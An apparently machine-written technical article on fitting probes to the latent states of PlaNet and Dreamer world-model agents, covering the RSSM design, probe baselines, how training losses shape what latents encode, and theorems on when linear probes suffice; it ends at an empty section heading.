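# Reading simulator state from the latents of PlaNet and Dreamer agents

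## The recurrent state-space model and how its latents are probed

PlaNet, DreamerV1, DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 are four generations of a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Danijar Hafner and co-workers at Google, DeepMind and the University of Toronto developed them between 2018 and 2023. Each agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change in response to actions. The network condenses the agent's observations so far into a vector of numbers, the latent, and computes the next latent from the current one instead of predicting images.

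Training does not assign particular numbers in a latent to particular quantities, such as the speed of a leg or the location of a door, so people cannot interpret the raw values by looking at them. But these agents train in simulators, which store the exact value of every speed and location. Researchers can therefore record latents alongside the true values and fit a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the true values from the latents. If the probe also succeeds on data it was not fitted to, the latents contain the information in some form. How much that success means depends on where the latents came from and what the same probe would have scored without them.

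### The simulator's state and the agent's images

A simulator of a walking robot stores each joint's angle and velocity, the body's position and any other values it needs to compute the next time step. The agent doesn't receive these values. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks in which the only observation is a 64 by 64 pixel camera image with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers.

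A single image rarely determines the full state. A still image of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed. In PlaNet's cartpole swing-up task, the camera is fixed, so the cart can move out of frame. Maze walls hide other rooms, and some quantities, such as temperature, may not be visible at all.

The standard formal description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the environment has a state s_t, drawn from a distribution p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where a_{t−1} is the last action. The observation o_t and the reward r_t each depend on s_t. The agent has only the observations and its own past actions, so it can only estimate s_t from that history. The PlaNet paper also uses s_t for a component of the learned model. The DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 papers use z_t for that component, which distinguishes it from the simulator's state.

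### The model, step by step

All four agents share one design of world model, the recurrent state-space model or RSSM. Its latent has two parts, a deterministic state h_t and a stochastic state z_t. Five components do the work at each step (the sign ∼ stands for drawing a sample):

- Deterministic state: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Prior: ẑ_t ∼ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- Posterior: z_t ∼ q(z_t | h_t, o_t)
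- Decoder: ô_t ∼ p(ô_t | h_t, z_t)
- Reward head: r̂_t ∼ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)

The function f is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its old state each update keeps. Its inputs are the previous deterministic state, the previous stochastic state and the last action. They do not include the current image, so h_t summarizes only the past.

The model computes two distributions over the stochastic state z_t, a prior and a posterior. The prior uses only h_t, which summarizes the past, to forecast what the current image will add. The posterior uses both h_t and the current image, which first passes through a convolutional encoder. While the agent is receiving images, the model draws z_t from the posterior. The decoder then reconstructs the image from the pair (h_t, z_t), and the reward head predicts the reward from the same pair. DreamerV2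 and DreamerV3 add a small network that predicts whether the episode will continue. Training improves the reconstructions and predictions, and also pulls the prior and posterior towards each other.

When the cart slides out of the frame, the next image shows an empty track, which gives the posterior little information beyond the cart's absence. Any estimate of the cart's current position must come from h_t, which received the last visible position through earlier values of z and has received every action since. When the cart returns, the posterior can correct the estimate from the image, and the correction reaches the next deterministic state only through z_t. Hafner and colleagues built PlaNet so that all information about an image has to pass through the sampling of z_t, which prevents the network from copying its input directly to the reconstruction.

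The latent state includes a stochastic part so that the model can represent several possible futures, whereas a purely deterministic model predicts only one. It also includes a deterministic part because a purely stochastic model has trouble remembering information that must pass through a new random sample at each step. In PlaNet's comparison of the designs, both parts mattered on all six tasks, and the agent did not learn without the stochastic part. Which part stores a given fact depends on the training loss.

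The model can also run without images, in an open-loop rollout. From a starting latent, it repeatedly computes h_t, draws z_t from the prior instead of the posterior, and takes the next action. The Dreamer papers call this imagination. *Biased Dreams* (2026), a study of how well such models estimate their own uncertainty, calls it a "prior rollout", which starts from a posterior latent and draws every later latent from the transition model alone.

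### Four agents, two uses of the model

The agents differ in the form and size of the latent and in what they do with rollouts.

| Agent | Stochastic state z_t | Deterministic state h_t | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Gaussian, 30 dimensions | 200 GRU units | Planning before each action, 12 steps ahead |
| DreamerV1 | Gaussian, 30 dimensions | Same RSSM design as PlaNet | Imagined training on 15-step rollouts |
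| DreamerV2 | 32 categorical variables of 32 classes | 600 units (Atari) | Imagined training on 15-step rollouts |
| DreamerV3 | Categorical variables, 64 classes each at the default size | 8,192 units at the default size | Imagined training on 15-step rollouts |

PlaNet chooses actions by searching with its model instead of using a separate network. Before each decision, it draws 1,000 candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the 100 with the highest totals. It then draws new candidates resembling those 100 and repeats the process, for ten rounds in total. The agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan, receives a new image and plans again.

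*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's world model for DreamerV1 but replaced the search with an actor network, which learns to choose actions, and a critic network, which learns to estimate future reward. Both learn from rollouts inside the model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) kept the actor and critic in DreamerV2 but changed the latent to 32 categorical variables, each taking one of 32 values. Written out, z_t is a string of 1,024 zeros and ones with exactly 32 ones, and it can carry at most 160 bits, five per variable. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) made DreamerV3 much wider, with a deterministic state of 12,288 units in the largest version.

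These widths come from the original papers, and other implementations use different ones. A probing result on "DreamerV3" may therefore concern a latent of quite a different size, and a probe on a larger latent has more parameters to fit.

The RSSM is still in use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants that keep the recurrent latent and drop the image decoder. In the main Dreamer line, however, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the RSSM with two transformers in Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. One compresses video frames and the other predicts the compressed frames. Dreamer 4 has no h_t of the kind described above, so results from probing the earlier agents may not carry over to it.

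### Why anyone wants to read the latent

An agent that plans in latent space predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. If a person could read that prediction, they could stop the action when the predicted consequences are bad. Watching the agent's behaviour doesn't allow this, because by then the consequences have already begun.

The agents normally produce nothing a person can check. PlaNet's planner works on latents and generates no images, which makes it fast enough to evaluate thousands of action sequences per decision. In one full Atari run, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined latents, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs it received.

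The decoder is a partial remedy because it can turn an imagined latent back into a picture. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists interpretation alongside learning as a purpose of the decoder, and Dreamer 4's developers decode its imagined sequences for viewing. But a decoded picture shows at most what the camera would show, so it leaves out a cart that is outside the frame and doesn't give speeds as numbers. A probe can in principle supply both the cart's position and numerical speeds.

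DreamerV3's actor chooses its actions without looking ahead, so to get a prediction to inspect, an overseer would have to run an extra rollout from the current latent, with the actor supplying the actions. The probe must also be accurate on latents from rollouts, since those are the ones that describe the future. A probe that works only while images are coming in could be used only to read the present state, which is already available from a camera and the simulator.

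### Fitting a probe

The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached small classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. To keep the probes from altering what they measured, they blocked the gradient, the training signal that would otherwise flow from the probes back into the network.

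To probe a world model, researchers freeze the trained agent and run it for many episodes. At every step, they store the latent x_i (h_t, z_t or both joined) and the true value y_i from the simulator. They then fit the probe on some of the episodes and score it on the rest.

The usual linear probe for a numerical variable is ridge regression. It looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

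Σ (y_i − wᵀx_i − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The sum measures the probe's squared error, and the added term penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. If X is the matrix whose rows are the latents and y the column of true values, both with their means subtracted, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. For any λ above zero this solution exists and is unique, so a poor score cannot be the fault of an optimiser that got stuck. With λ at zero the formula breaks down on the categorical latents of DreamerV2 and V3. Exactly one class of each variable is active at a time, so the entries belonging to a variable always sum to one, and XᵀX has no inverse. For a variable with a few discrete values, such as the colour of an object, logistic regression takes the place of ridge regression: it computes softmax(Wx + b), a probability for each class.

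A nonlinear probe replaces the linear map with a small multilayer network. This affects how the result should be interpreted as well as how accurate it is. Suppose a latent stores a robot's direction as the sine and cosine of an angle. The latent contains the angle, and a small network can compute it over a full turn, but a linear probe can only read off the sine and cosine. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and presenting it in a usable form by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

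A good linear score shows that the latent encodes the variable in a simple form that other linear layers could use directly. A good nonlinear score shows only that the latent determines the variable, and the probe may have done part of the computation needed to extract it. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a signal can add information about its source. So neither kind of probe on an RSSM latent can recover facts that the history of images, actions and other inputs did not determine, beyond what it can guess from regularities in the data.

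Reinforcement learning researchers were probing for positions and game scores before most of the work on Dreamer latents. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such probes need hand-made labels for each environment and that nobody had shown that probe scores track how well an agent plays. They instead probed for the presence of a reward and for an expert's next action, and found that the reward probe's score did track performance across nine Atari games. Their objection matters when choosing between training methods, but less when the aim is to find out what a latent contains, because the hand-labelled variables are then the ones of interest.

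### What a score means

For numerical variables the common score is R², the share of a variable's variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the variable).

Suppose a position has a standard deviation of 10 and the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is 5. The variance is 100 and the mean squared error is 25, so R² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. Even with an R² of 0.75, the probe is typically off by half a standard deviation. A typical error of a tenth of a standard deviation corresponds to an R² of 0.99.

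R² also depends on how much the variable varies in the data. An error of 5 on episodes where the position has a standard deviation of only 5 gives an R² of zero, though the probe is no less precise than before. Two R² values are therefore comparable only if the variable has about the same spread in both datasets. On new data, R² can also be negative, which happens when the probe predicts worse than the mean does.

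### The comparisons a result needs

A constant guess is the minimum baseline for a probe. Always guessing the mean gives an R² of zero, but for other measures the baseline has to be calculated. For example, *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modified world model and probes it alongside DreamerV3 in a toy environment. Each image contains one geometric shape on top of a random video frame. The agent's actions change the shape's colour, size and type, while its position is random at every step. There are four colours, four types and three sizes, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent on colour and type and 33 per cent on size.

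For position, they derived the squared error of the best constant guess, the centre of the image. A coordinate distributed uniformly over a range of width w has variance w²/12, so two coordinates together have w²/6. The width depends on the size of the shape, because a larger shape must stay further from the edge. Averaged over the three sizes, the squared error is 0.0711 in units of the image width squared. The probe on DreamerV3's latent had an error of 0.006, which gives an R² of about 0.92 relative to the constant guess. The probe on the StarWM latent had an error of 0.066, which might look small without this baseline but gives an R² of only about 0.07.

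A high probe score doesn't show that the agent remembers a variable if the current image already shows it. Researchers can test for memory by fitting the same kind of probe to the output of an image encoder that has no recurrent state. If the score is as high as it is for the latent, the current image is enough to explain the result. The RSSM must have carried information forward if the variable can be decoded from the latent but not from the encoder's output, as one would expect for velocities or objects out of view. Probing h_t alone is a weaker test. Because h_t is computed before the current image is received, anything decoded from it comes from earlier steps, but for something that moves slowly, the previous image is nearly as good as the current one.

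An untrained network is a less obvious but often instructive control. Random layers scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe can recover some of the original information or even predict better from the scrambled features than from the raw input. Alain and Bengio placed probes along an untrained network for handwritten digits, and the test error fell from 8 to 2 per cent. A recurrent network with random weights also retains traces of its recent inputs. A probe on a trained RSSM should therefore beat the same probe on an RSSM of equal size with its initial weights, and only the margin between them can be attributed to training.

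Finally, the test data must come from episodes that were not used to fit the probe, because successive frames of an episode are nearly identical. If all frames are shuffled before they are split, almost every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set, and a flexible probe can score well by memorising the training frames. The danger is greatest for variables that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as the layout of a maze, because identifying the episode is enough to give the answer. Zhang and colleagues split 70 to 30 with equal class proportions on both sides and do not say whether they kept whole episodes together. This could decide the result in a maze, but it matters little in their environment, where the position and the background change at random at every step.

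### Frozen probes and jointly trained heads

Some studies train a network to predict a true simulator variable alongside the world model, and let its gradient flow into the latent. This jointly trained head resembles a probe, but training it pushes the latent to contain the variable. A good score therefore shows that an RSSM can carry the variable when trained to, but doesn't show whether the latent would have carried it without that training.

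Every RSSM already has one such head, the reward head. If a variable largely determines the reward, as forward speed does in a running task, training the reward head encourages the latent to encode that variable, even when no gradient from the probe reaches the latent. Training the decoder has the same effect for any quantity that the agent receives as a numerical input, since the decoder has to reconstruct it.

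The strength of the effect varies by agent. In the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues blocked the reward gradient from reaching the latent and tested the agent on 55 Atari games. Scores fell on 22 games, rose on 15 and stayed about level on 18. When they blocked the image gradient instead, scores fell on 51. This suggests that the image gradient shapes DreamerV2's latent more than the reward gradient does, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured game scores and not the content of the latent.

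A jointly trained head may be acceptable for inspecting an agent's predictions, and it is likely to be more accurate than a probe. But someone must decide before training which variables will matter.

### Latents with and without images

The same probe can give very different results on posterior latents, which are computed using the current image, and on latents from an open-loop rollout. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the random video backgrounds shows how large the gap can be. They froze each world model and concatenated h_t (512 numbers in their version of DreamerV3) with z_t (1,024 numbers). They then trained nonlinear probes with two hidden layers of 256 units on these vectors, using 500 episodes of random actions. In 200 further episodes, they ran the models for 15 steps on actions alone. Because the environment's rules are simple, they could compute the true colour, size and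 type at the end of each rollout from the starting values and the actions.

| Variable (DreamerV3) | With image | After 15 steps without images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.9% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Size | 98.9% | 87.5% | 33% |
| Type of shape | 69.4% | 28.9% | 25% |

The probe reads colour almost as well after the rollout as before it. It reads the type of shape moderately well from posterior latents, but its accuracy falls close to chance after the rollout. Testing only with images would therefore suggest that the model partly grasps shape, while an overseer relying on its rollouts would get answers little better than random. The size result is less certain than it appears because the standard deviation across the three training runs is 14 percentage points.

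A drop of this kind can have several causes. The rollout may have lost the information. It may instead encode the information differently from the posterior latents on which the probe was trained, in which case a new probe fitted on rollout latents would recover it. Or the world may be unpredictable, so that no model could do better. Zhang and colleagues left out the position after 15 steps for this reason, since by then the true position has no connection with the starting point. The first two causes call for different remedies, and only refitting the probe on rollouts can distinguish them.

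## What training puts into the latent and what the decoder supplies

A probe can find a variable only if the latent contains information about it, and training determines much of what the latent contains. The PlaNet and Dreamer papers give their training losses, so before fitting a probe, one can work out which variables the latent is likely to contain and whether to look for them in h_t or z_t.

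### Reconstruction and the KL term

PlaNet's training aims to make the recorded images probable under the model. That probability is too hard to compute directly, so Hafner and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

ln p(o_1, …, o_T | actions) ≥ Σ_t ( E[ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t)] − E[KL(q(z_t | h_t, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t))] ).

E is an average over latents drawn from the posterior. The term ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t) measures reconstruction. PlaNet's decoder outputs a Gaussian with variance 1 for every pixel value, so this term equals minus half the sum of squared pixel errors, plus a constant. Rewards have a term of the same form.

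The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, the average of ln q(z_t) − ln p(z_t) over draws from the posterior. It measures how much information z_t adds beyond what could be predicted from h_t. If the prior assigns equal probability to 256 options and the posterior puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 256, or about 5.5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the image adds no information, the posterior equals the prior and the divergence is zero.

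The reconstruction and divergence terms are both in nats, so they trade off one for one. Storing a detail in z_t improves the training objective only if it improves the reconstruction by more nats than it adds to the divergence.

### A small object in a large image

In a 64 by 64 RGB image with brightness from 0 to 1, an object of 4 by 4 pixels covers 16 pixels, or 48 numbers. If the object differs from a plain background by 0.5 in every channel and the decoder draws only the background, each of the 48 numbers is off by 0.5, which adds ½ × 48 × 0.5² = 6 nats to the reconstruction loss. If the object jumps at random between the 256 cells of a 16 by 16 grid, recording its cell in z_t takes ln 256 ≈ 5.5 nats, so the model gains about half a nat by storing the position.

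At a contrast of 0.2, reconstructing the same object reduces the loss by only ½ × 48 × 0.04 = 0.96 nats. Encoding its position still adds 5.5 nats, so the total loss is lower if the latent omits the object and the decoder outputs empty background.

Storing a rough position can be worse than storing none. Suppose z_t narrows the high-contrast object down to four cells. The divergence falls to 4.2 nats, but at best the decoder can draw the object faintly across all four cells, which still loses 4.5 nats. The total of 8.7 is higher than for storing the exact position (5.5) or storing nothing (6). An encoder that learned the position gradually would have to pass through this higher loss, so training might leave the object out even where storing its exact position would be better.

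Most objects don't jump at random, however. If an object stands still or moves predictably, and h_t carries its position forward, the model needs to encode the position only once and benefits in every frame. Over the 50-frame sequences PlaNet trains on, the model gains 48 nats from representing even the object with contrast 0.2, far more than the 5.5 needed to locate it. The same applies to small inventory icons that stay in one place on a game screen. Until the recurrent network has learned to carry the position forward, though, the model has to encode it again in every frame and use the full 5.5 nats each time.

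### How the versions set the price

PlaNet leaves the KL term unscaled but allows 3 "free nats". Any divergence below 3 nats counts as 3, so reducing it further does not lower the loss. Since e³ is about 20, the latent can gain enough information from each image to identify one of about 20 equally likely alternatives without increasing the KL term. DreamerV1 multiplies the KL term by a weight β. DreamerV2 introduced KL balancing, which *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) describes as scaling the term's two components separately to encourage an accurate prior.

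DreamerV3 computes the divergence twice. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version of the DreamerV3 paper published in *Nature*, give the loss as

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep,

where L_pred covers the errors in images, rewards and episode endings, and

L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p)), L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p))).

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat its argument as a constant. L_dyn therefore trains the prior to predict the posterior. L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from storing information that can't be predicted from h_t, but its weight is only a tenth of L_dyn's. Neither loss contributes a gradient when the divergence is below 1 nat.

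Detailed scenes need a strong penalty because much of what they contain is irrelevant to control, but games with simple graphics need a weak one because a few pixels may decide the outcome. Hafner and colleagues found that combining free nats with a low weight on L_rep let them use one setting for all their tasks.

For the 4 by 4 object, the settings change the lowest contrast at which the position is worth storing:

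| Loss | Cost of the exact position | Lowest contrast worth storing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bound, random position | 5.5 nats | 0.48 |
| PlaNet, 3 free nats, random position | 2.5 nats | 0.33 |
| DreamerV3, 1 free nat and weight 0.1, random position | 0.45 nats | 0.14 |
| Plain bound, position predictable for 50 frames | 0.11 nats per frame | 0.07 |

These thresholds assume that nothing else in the image uses up the free nats. In a busy scene, other changes will use them up, which raises the thresholds for PlaNet and DreamerV3. The order of the thresholds should stay the same, so a DreamerV3 latent is still more likely than a PlaNet latent to contain faint or unpredictable details. In the toy environment with video backgrounds, a probe could read the shape's randomly changing position from DreamerV3's latent, which fits this expectation.

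### What the decoder's weights can hold

The KL term penalises the information that the latent takes in at each frame, but nothing in the loss penalises information stored in the network's weights. The decoder uses the same weights for every image, so they can store whatever looks the same in all images, such as the texture of a floor, a fixed backdrop or the shape of the robot's leg. The latent needs to supply only what varies, such as the angle of the leg. If the simulator picks a new floor colour for each episode, the colour has to enter the latent, but only once per episode.

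A sharp decoded image is weak evidence of what the latent contains. The image may show a detailed room even when the latent contains little more than the camera's position and direction, because the decoder supplies the rest. For the same reason, an imagined frame in a rollout can look convincing because the scenery is right, even though the few numbers that matter are wrong.

A probe can also store information in its weights. In a maze that never changes, the agent's location determines which walls surround it. A probe trained to predict those walls could read the location from the latent and look up the walls in its weights. To test whether the latent contains the layout itself, researchers need to vary the maze between episodes and test the probe on mazes left out of its training.

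Variables that always change together raise a similar problem. If a door is open exactly when a lamp is lit, the latent can store one fact and the decoder can draw both. Probes for the door and the lamp will then score equally well. Finding out which one the latent tracks requires episodes where the door is open while the lamp is off, or the reverse.

### Dividing the information between h_t and z_t

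Because the decoder receives h_t as well as z_t, z_t has to supply only what is new in the current image. This leads to different expectations for different kinds of variable:

| Variable | Example | Expected in h_t | Expected in z_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | An object that has left the view | Yes, if it helps to predict later images or rewards | Not needed |
| Visible and predictable | The angle of a smoothly swinging limb | Yes, as a forecast | A correction, possibly also a copy |
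| Visible and surprising | An enemy that appears at random | Only from the next step on | Yes |
| Without effect on images or rewards | An internal counter of the simulator | No reason to store it | No reason to store it |

The second row is marked "possibly" because the KL term penalises information in z_t that h_t doesn't predict, but not information that repeats what h_t already holds. If h_t predicts the limb's angle exactly, the prior and the posterior can both encode that angle in z_t, and the divergence remains zero. A probe that reads a predictable variable from z_t alone therefore doesn't contradict the scheme. The firmer prediction is that a probe on h_t should fail to recover a surprising variable when it appears, but recover it one step later. The division between h_t and z_t can't arise in agents that have only one of them.

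The KL term trains the model to keep quantities that no single image shows, such as a limb's speed, in h_t. The decoder can draw the current frame without information about speed, so the reconstruction term alone does not train the model to store it. But without speed, the prior will predict the limb's next position less accurately, and the divergence will rise.

The same reasoning applies to memory. Once an object has left the view, the decoder doesn't need it, and keeping it in h_t helps only if it later returns or affects a reward. The network can learn to keep it for its return only when the departure and the return fall within one training sequence, which is 50 steps long in PlaNet and 64 in DreamerV3. DreamerV3's training sequences start from latents saved during play, so they can include older information, but training does not propagate errors back past the start of a sequence. To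 remember an object for longer, the network has to rely on what it learned over shorter gaps.

Training also tests forecasts only one step ahead, since each prior starts from a latent that the previous image has just corrected. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues point out that a model with perfect one-step predictions would also make perfect long-range predictions, but that the best one-step predictor of limited capacity is generally not the best over many steps. So even a variable that training puts firmly into posterior latents may drift or fade in an open-loop rollout. The paper introduces latent overshooting, a training term for longer forecasts, but the final agent did not need it.

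### Object vanishing

The worked example implies that small objects are at risk, and an early study of DreamerV1 reported this problem. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) examined five simulated robotics tasks, three from the DeepMind Control Suite (a standard set of simulated control tasks) and two they designed to represent industrial work. Images decoded from Dreamer's latents did not show small or thin objects in their correct places, although the tasks depended on those objects. Okada and Taniguchi called this "object vanishing".

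They attribute this to a weak training signal. An error over a few pixels is a tiny part of the total, which larger objects and textures dominate, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to represent the object. The arithmetic above supports this. A varying texture that differs from the decoder's output by only 0.1 across all 12,288 numbers of the image adds 61 nats to the error, ten times as much as the high-contrast object.

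To address this, Okada and Taniguchi removed the decoder and trained the latent by contrastive learning, which requires the model to pick out the image that belongs to a latent from among many others. An object's size on the screen then matters less, because a small difference can be enough to tell two images apart. Hafner and colleagues had already tried a simpler contrastive loss for DreamerV1, and it performed markedly worse than reconstruction. Okada and Taniguchi's version added random cropping of the images and a separate linear model of how latents change. It scored higher than Dreamer and several agents without world models on all five tasks.

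The decoded pictures and the scores are only indirect evidence of what the latent contains. If an object is missing from a picture, the latent may lack it, or the decoder may have failed to draw it even though the latent contains it. The first explanation is more likely because training rewarded the decoder for using such information, but only a probe for the object's position could determine which is correct. The new training improved the scores, but the improvement doesn't establish why it helped.

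Later work did not settle whether dropping the decoder is better. *DreamingV2* (2022) combined contrastive training with DreamerV2's categorical latents and did significantly better on several tasks with a simulated 3D robot arm, including lifting an object, opening a door and putting a peg into a hole. Burchi and Timofte rebuilt DreamerV3 without using image error to train the latent. Their agent learns by predicting rewards, the end of the episode, expected future reward and the actions it has just taken. When they replaced the backgrounds of control tasks with unrelated real-world videos, DreamerV3 reconstructed background details and sometimes missed what the task required, while their agent better separated task-relevant details from the background. This test is especially unfavourable to a pixel loss because the video fills most of the image and cannot be fully predicted.

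MuDreamer keeps a decoder for viewing, but a stop-gradient prevents the decoder's pixel error from training the latent. The decoder is therefore a probe that outputs images. After five context images, it produced 59 further frames from imagined latents that looked much like Dreamer's. So an RSSM can hold a good deal of the visible scene without being trained on pixel error, at least in tasks where reward depends on how the body moves. Fitting the same decoder to an untrained RSSM would show how much of this comes from training.

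The most recent comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, reports that DreamerV3 with its reconstruction decoder generally beat two variants without it, both on control tasks with numerical inputs and on Craftax, a survival game played from images. Among the exceptions, agents that explored by practising distinguishable skills did better in Craftax without the decoder. The variants also differ in their auxiliary networks and loss scales, so the comparison does not isolate the decoder's effect.

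### Image gradients and reward gradients

Predicting rewards can also train the latent to encode a small object, if hitting or missing it changes the score. This effect is weak in PlaNet because the reward head is a Gaussian with variance 1. Failing to predict a reward of 1 adds half a nat to the loss, a twelfth of what leaving the high-contrast object out of the image adds. DreamerV3 predicts a probability for each of a set of reward levels, and giving the correct level a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6 nats. DreamerV3's latent should therefore be more likely to encode an object that determines the reward, though rewards are rare in many tasks and images arrive at every step.

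Before DreamerV3, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, had compared the two signals in agents that plan with a learned model, as PlaNet does. One model predicted only rewards, and four others predicted images as well. To rule out differences in exploration, they trained all five on the same recorded data. The design closest to PlaNet computes both its transitions and its rewards from a latent:

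| Task (score out of 1,000) | Rewards only | Images and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 217 | 502 |
| Walker, walking | 300 | 552 |
| Finger, spinning | 171 | 373 |
| Cartpole, swing-up | 258 | 413 |
| Cartpole, balancing | 415 | 544 |
| Cup, catching a ball | 985 | 996 |
| Reacher, easy version | 996 | 994 |

Image prediction made a large difference on the tasks with complicated movement and almost none on the last two, where the reward-only model already scored close to the maximum. Babaeizadeh and colleagues also found that task scores correlated more closely with image prediction accuracy than with reward prediction accuracy.

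The *Nature* paper on DreamerV3 reports the corresponding experiment for a full Dreamer agent. On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction gradient or the reward and value prediction gradients from shaping the latent, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradient, though the reward and value gradients improved it further on some tasks. This agrees with the DreamerV2 ablation on Atari. Blocking the reward gradient even helped on some Atari games, so Hafner and colleagues suggested that a latent less tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

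DreamerV3 gets most of its training signal from image errors, but it can still lose small objects because that signal is proportional to area and contrast. Its latents should therefore hold large visible variables whether or not they affect the reward, but it is less certain that they hold small ones. Both ablations measured only scores, so testing this would require probing each ablated model.

### When a linear probe should be enough

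The loss influences what information the latent contains but hardly constrains how the latent encodes it. If we passed every h_t of a trained RSSM through an invertible nonlinear function and adjusted the surrounding networks to undo it, the reconstructions, rewards and divergence would stay the same, and so would the loss. A linear probe that worked before the change might fail afterwards. So if linear probes do work on an RSSM, something besides the loss must explain it, such as the architecture or the course of training.

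Theorems from 2026 give conditions under which a linear map must suffice for a different family of models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA has no decoder. It trains an encoder to give related observations similar representations, and needs some safeguard against giving every observation the same one. LeJEPA uses a loss term that pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

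Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider worlds with N true variables s that are independent of one another, keep the same distribution over time and change by a deterministic step plus independent noise. In the central case, s is standard Gaussian and the next state is

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive states. Write φ(s) for the representation that the encoder produces when the true state is s. If φ(s) is itself standard Gaussian, then

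E‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N,

with equality only if φ(s) = Qs for an orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation or reflection. Every perfectly trained encoder thus contains the true variables in linear form, and a linear probe can recover them exactly.

The proof splits each coordinate of φ into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one step to the next, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part makes successive representations less alike, so the best encoder has none.

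Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that within this class of worlds the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. With other distributions, the most predictable feature of a variable still always rises or always falls as the variable increases, but the relationship is curved. A small nonlinear probe could correct for the curve, while a linear one would be only approximately right.

For imperfect training, they bound the average squared distance between φ(s) and Qs by D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). Here δ is how far the encoder's loss is above its minimum, and ε is how far the covariance of the representation is from the identity matrix. D is about 5.6δ at ρ = 0.9 and about 50δ at ρ = 0.99. Successive frames of a simulator are usually very similar, so for the same δ the bound allows a much larger departure from linearity than it would at a lower ρ.

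Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add actions to that theorem in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. They assume that the observation determines the state completely, that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action plus Gaussian noise, and that the representation is again standard Gaussian. Actions must also vary in every direction even when the state is given, because otherwise the data are not enough to determine what each action does. Finally, the variables must be similarly predictable, in the sense that λ_min > λ_max², where λ_min and λ_max are the shares of variance that can be predicted in the least and most predictable directions. Training to the optimum then recovers both the state and its response to actions, up to one common rotation or reflection.

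The condition on predictability is strict. If the most predictable direction has a share of 0.99, the least predictable must have more than 0.98. A world with a steady position (0.99) and an erratic speed (0.5) fails because a nonlinear function of the position is easier to predict than the speed. Linear recovery is then no longer guaranteed, though it may still be possible. The requirement on actions can also fail if a trained agent almost always takes the same action in the same situation.

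RSSM training does not meet the assumptions of either theorem. Its loss has no term that makes the latents as a whole Gaussian. PlaNet's z_t is Gaussian only around a mean that depends on h_t. An earlier version of the agent also used a fixed prior shared by all steps, but the final version dropped it. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, z_t is categorical, so it cannot be a rotation of a continuous state. The theorems also assume that the representation has as many dimensions as the world has variables, but h_t alone has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The simulators do not meet the assumptions either, because joints have limits, feet hit the ground, and a single image does not determine speed.

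Two features of the agents may still favour linear probes, though neither guarantees a good linear score. A probe on a wide h_t can combine thousands of different functions of the state, and a weighted sum of many curves can come close to a straight line. DreamerV3 also predicts reward with a one-layer network, which can use a quantity more easily if the latent already represents it simply.

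## Positions and velocities in PlaNet on the DeepMind Control Suite

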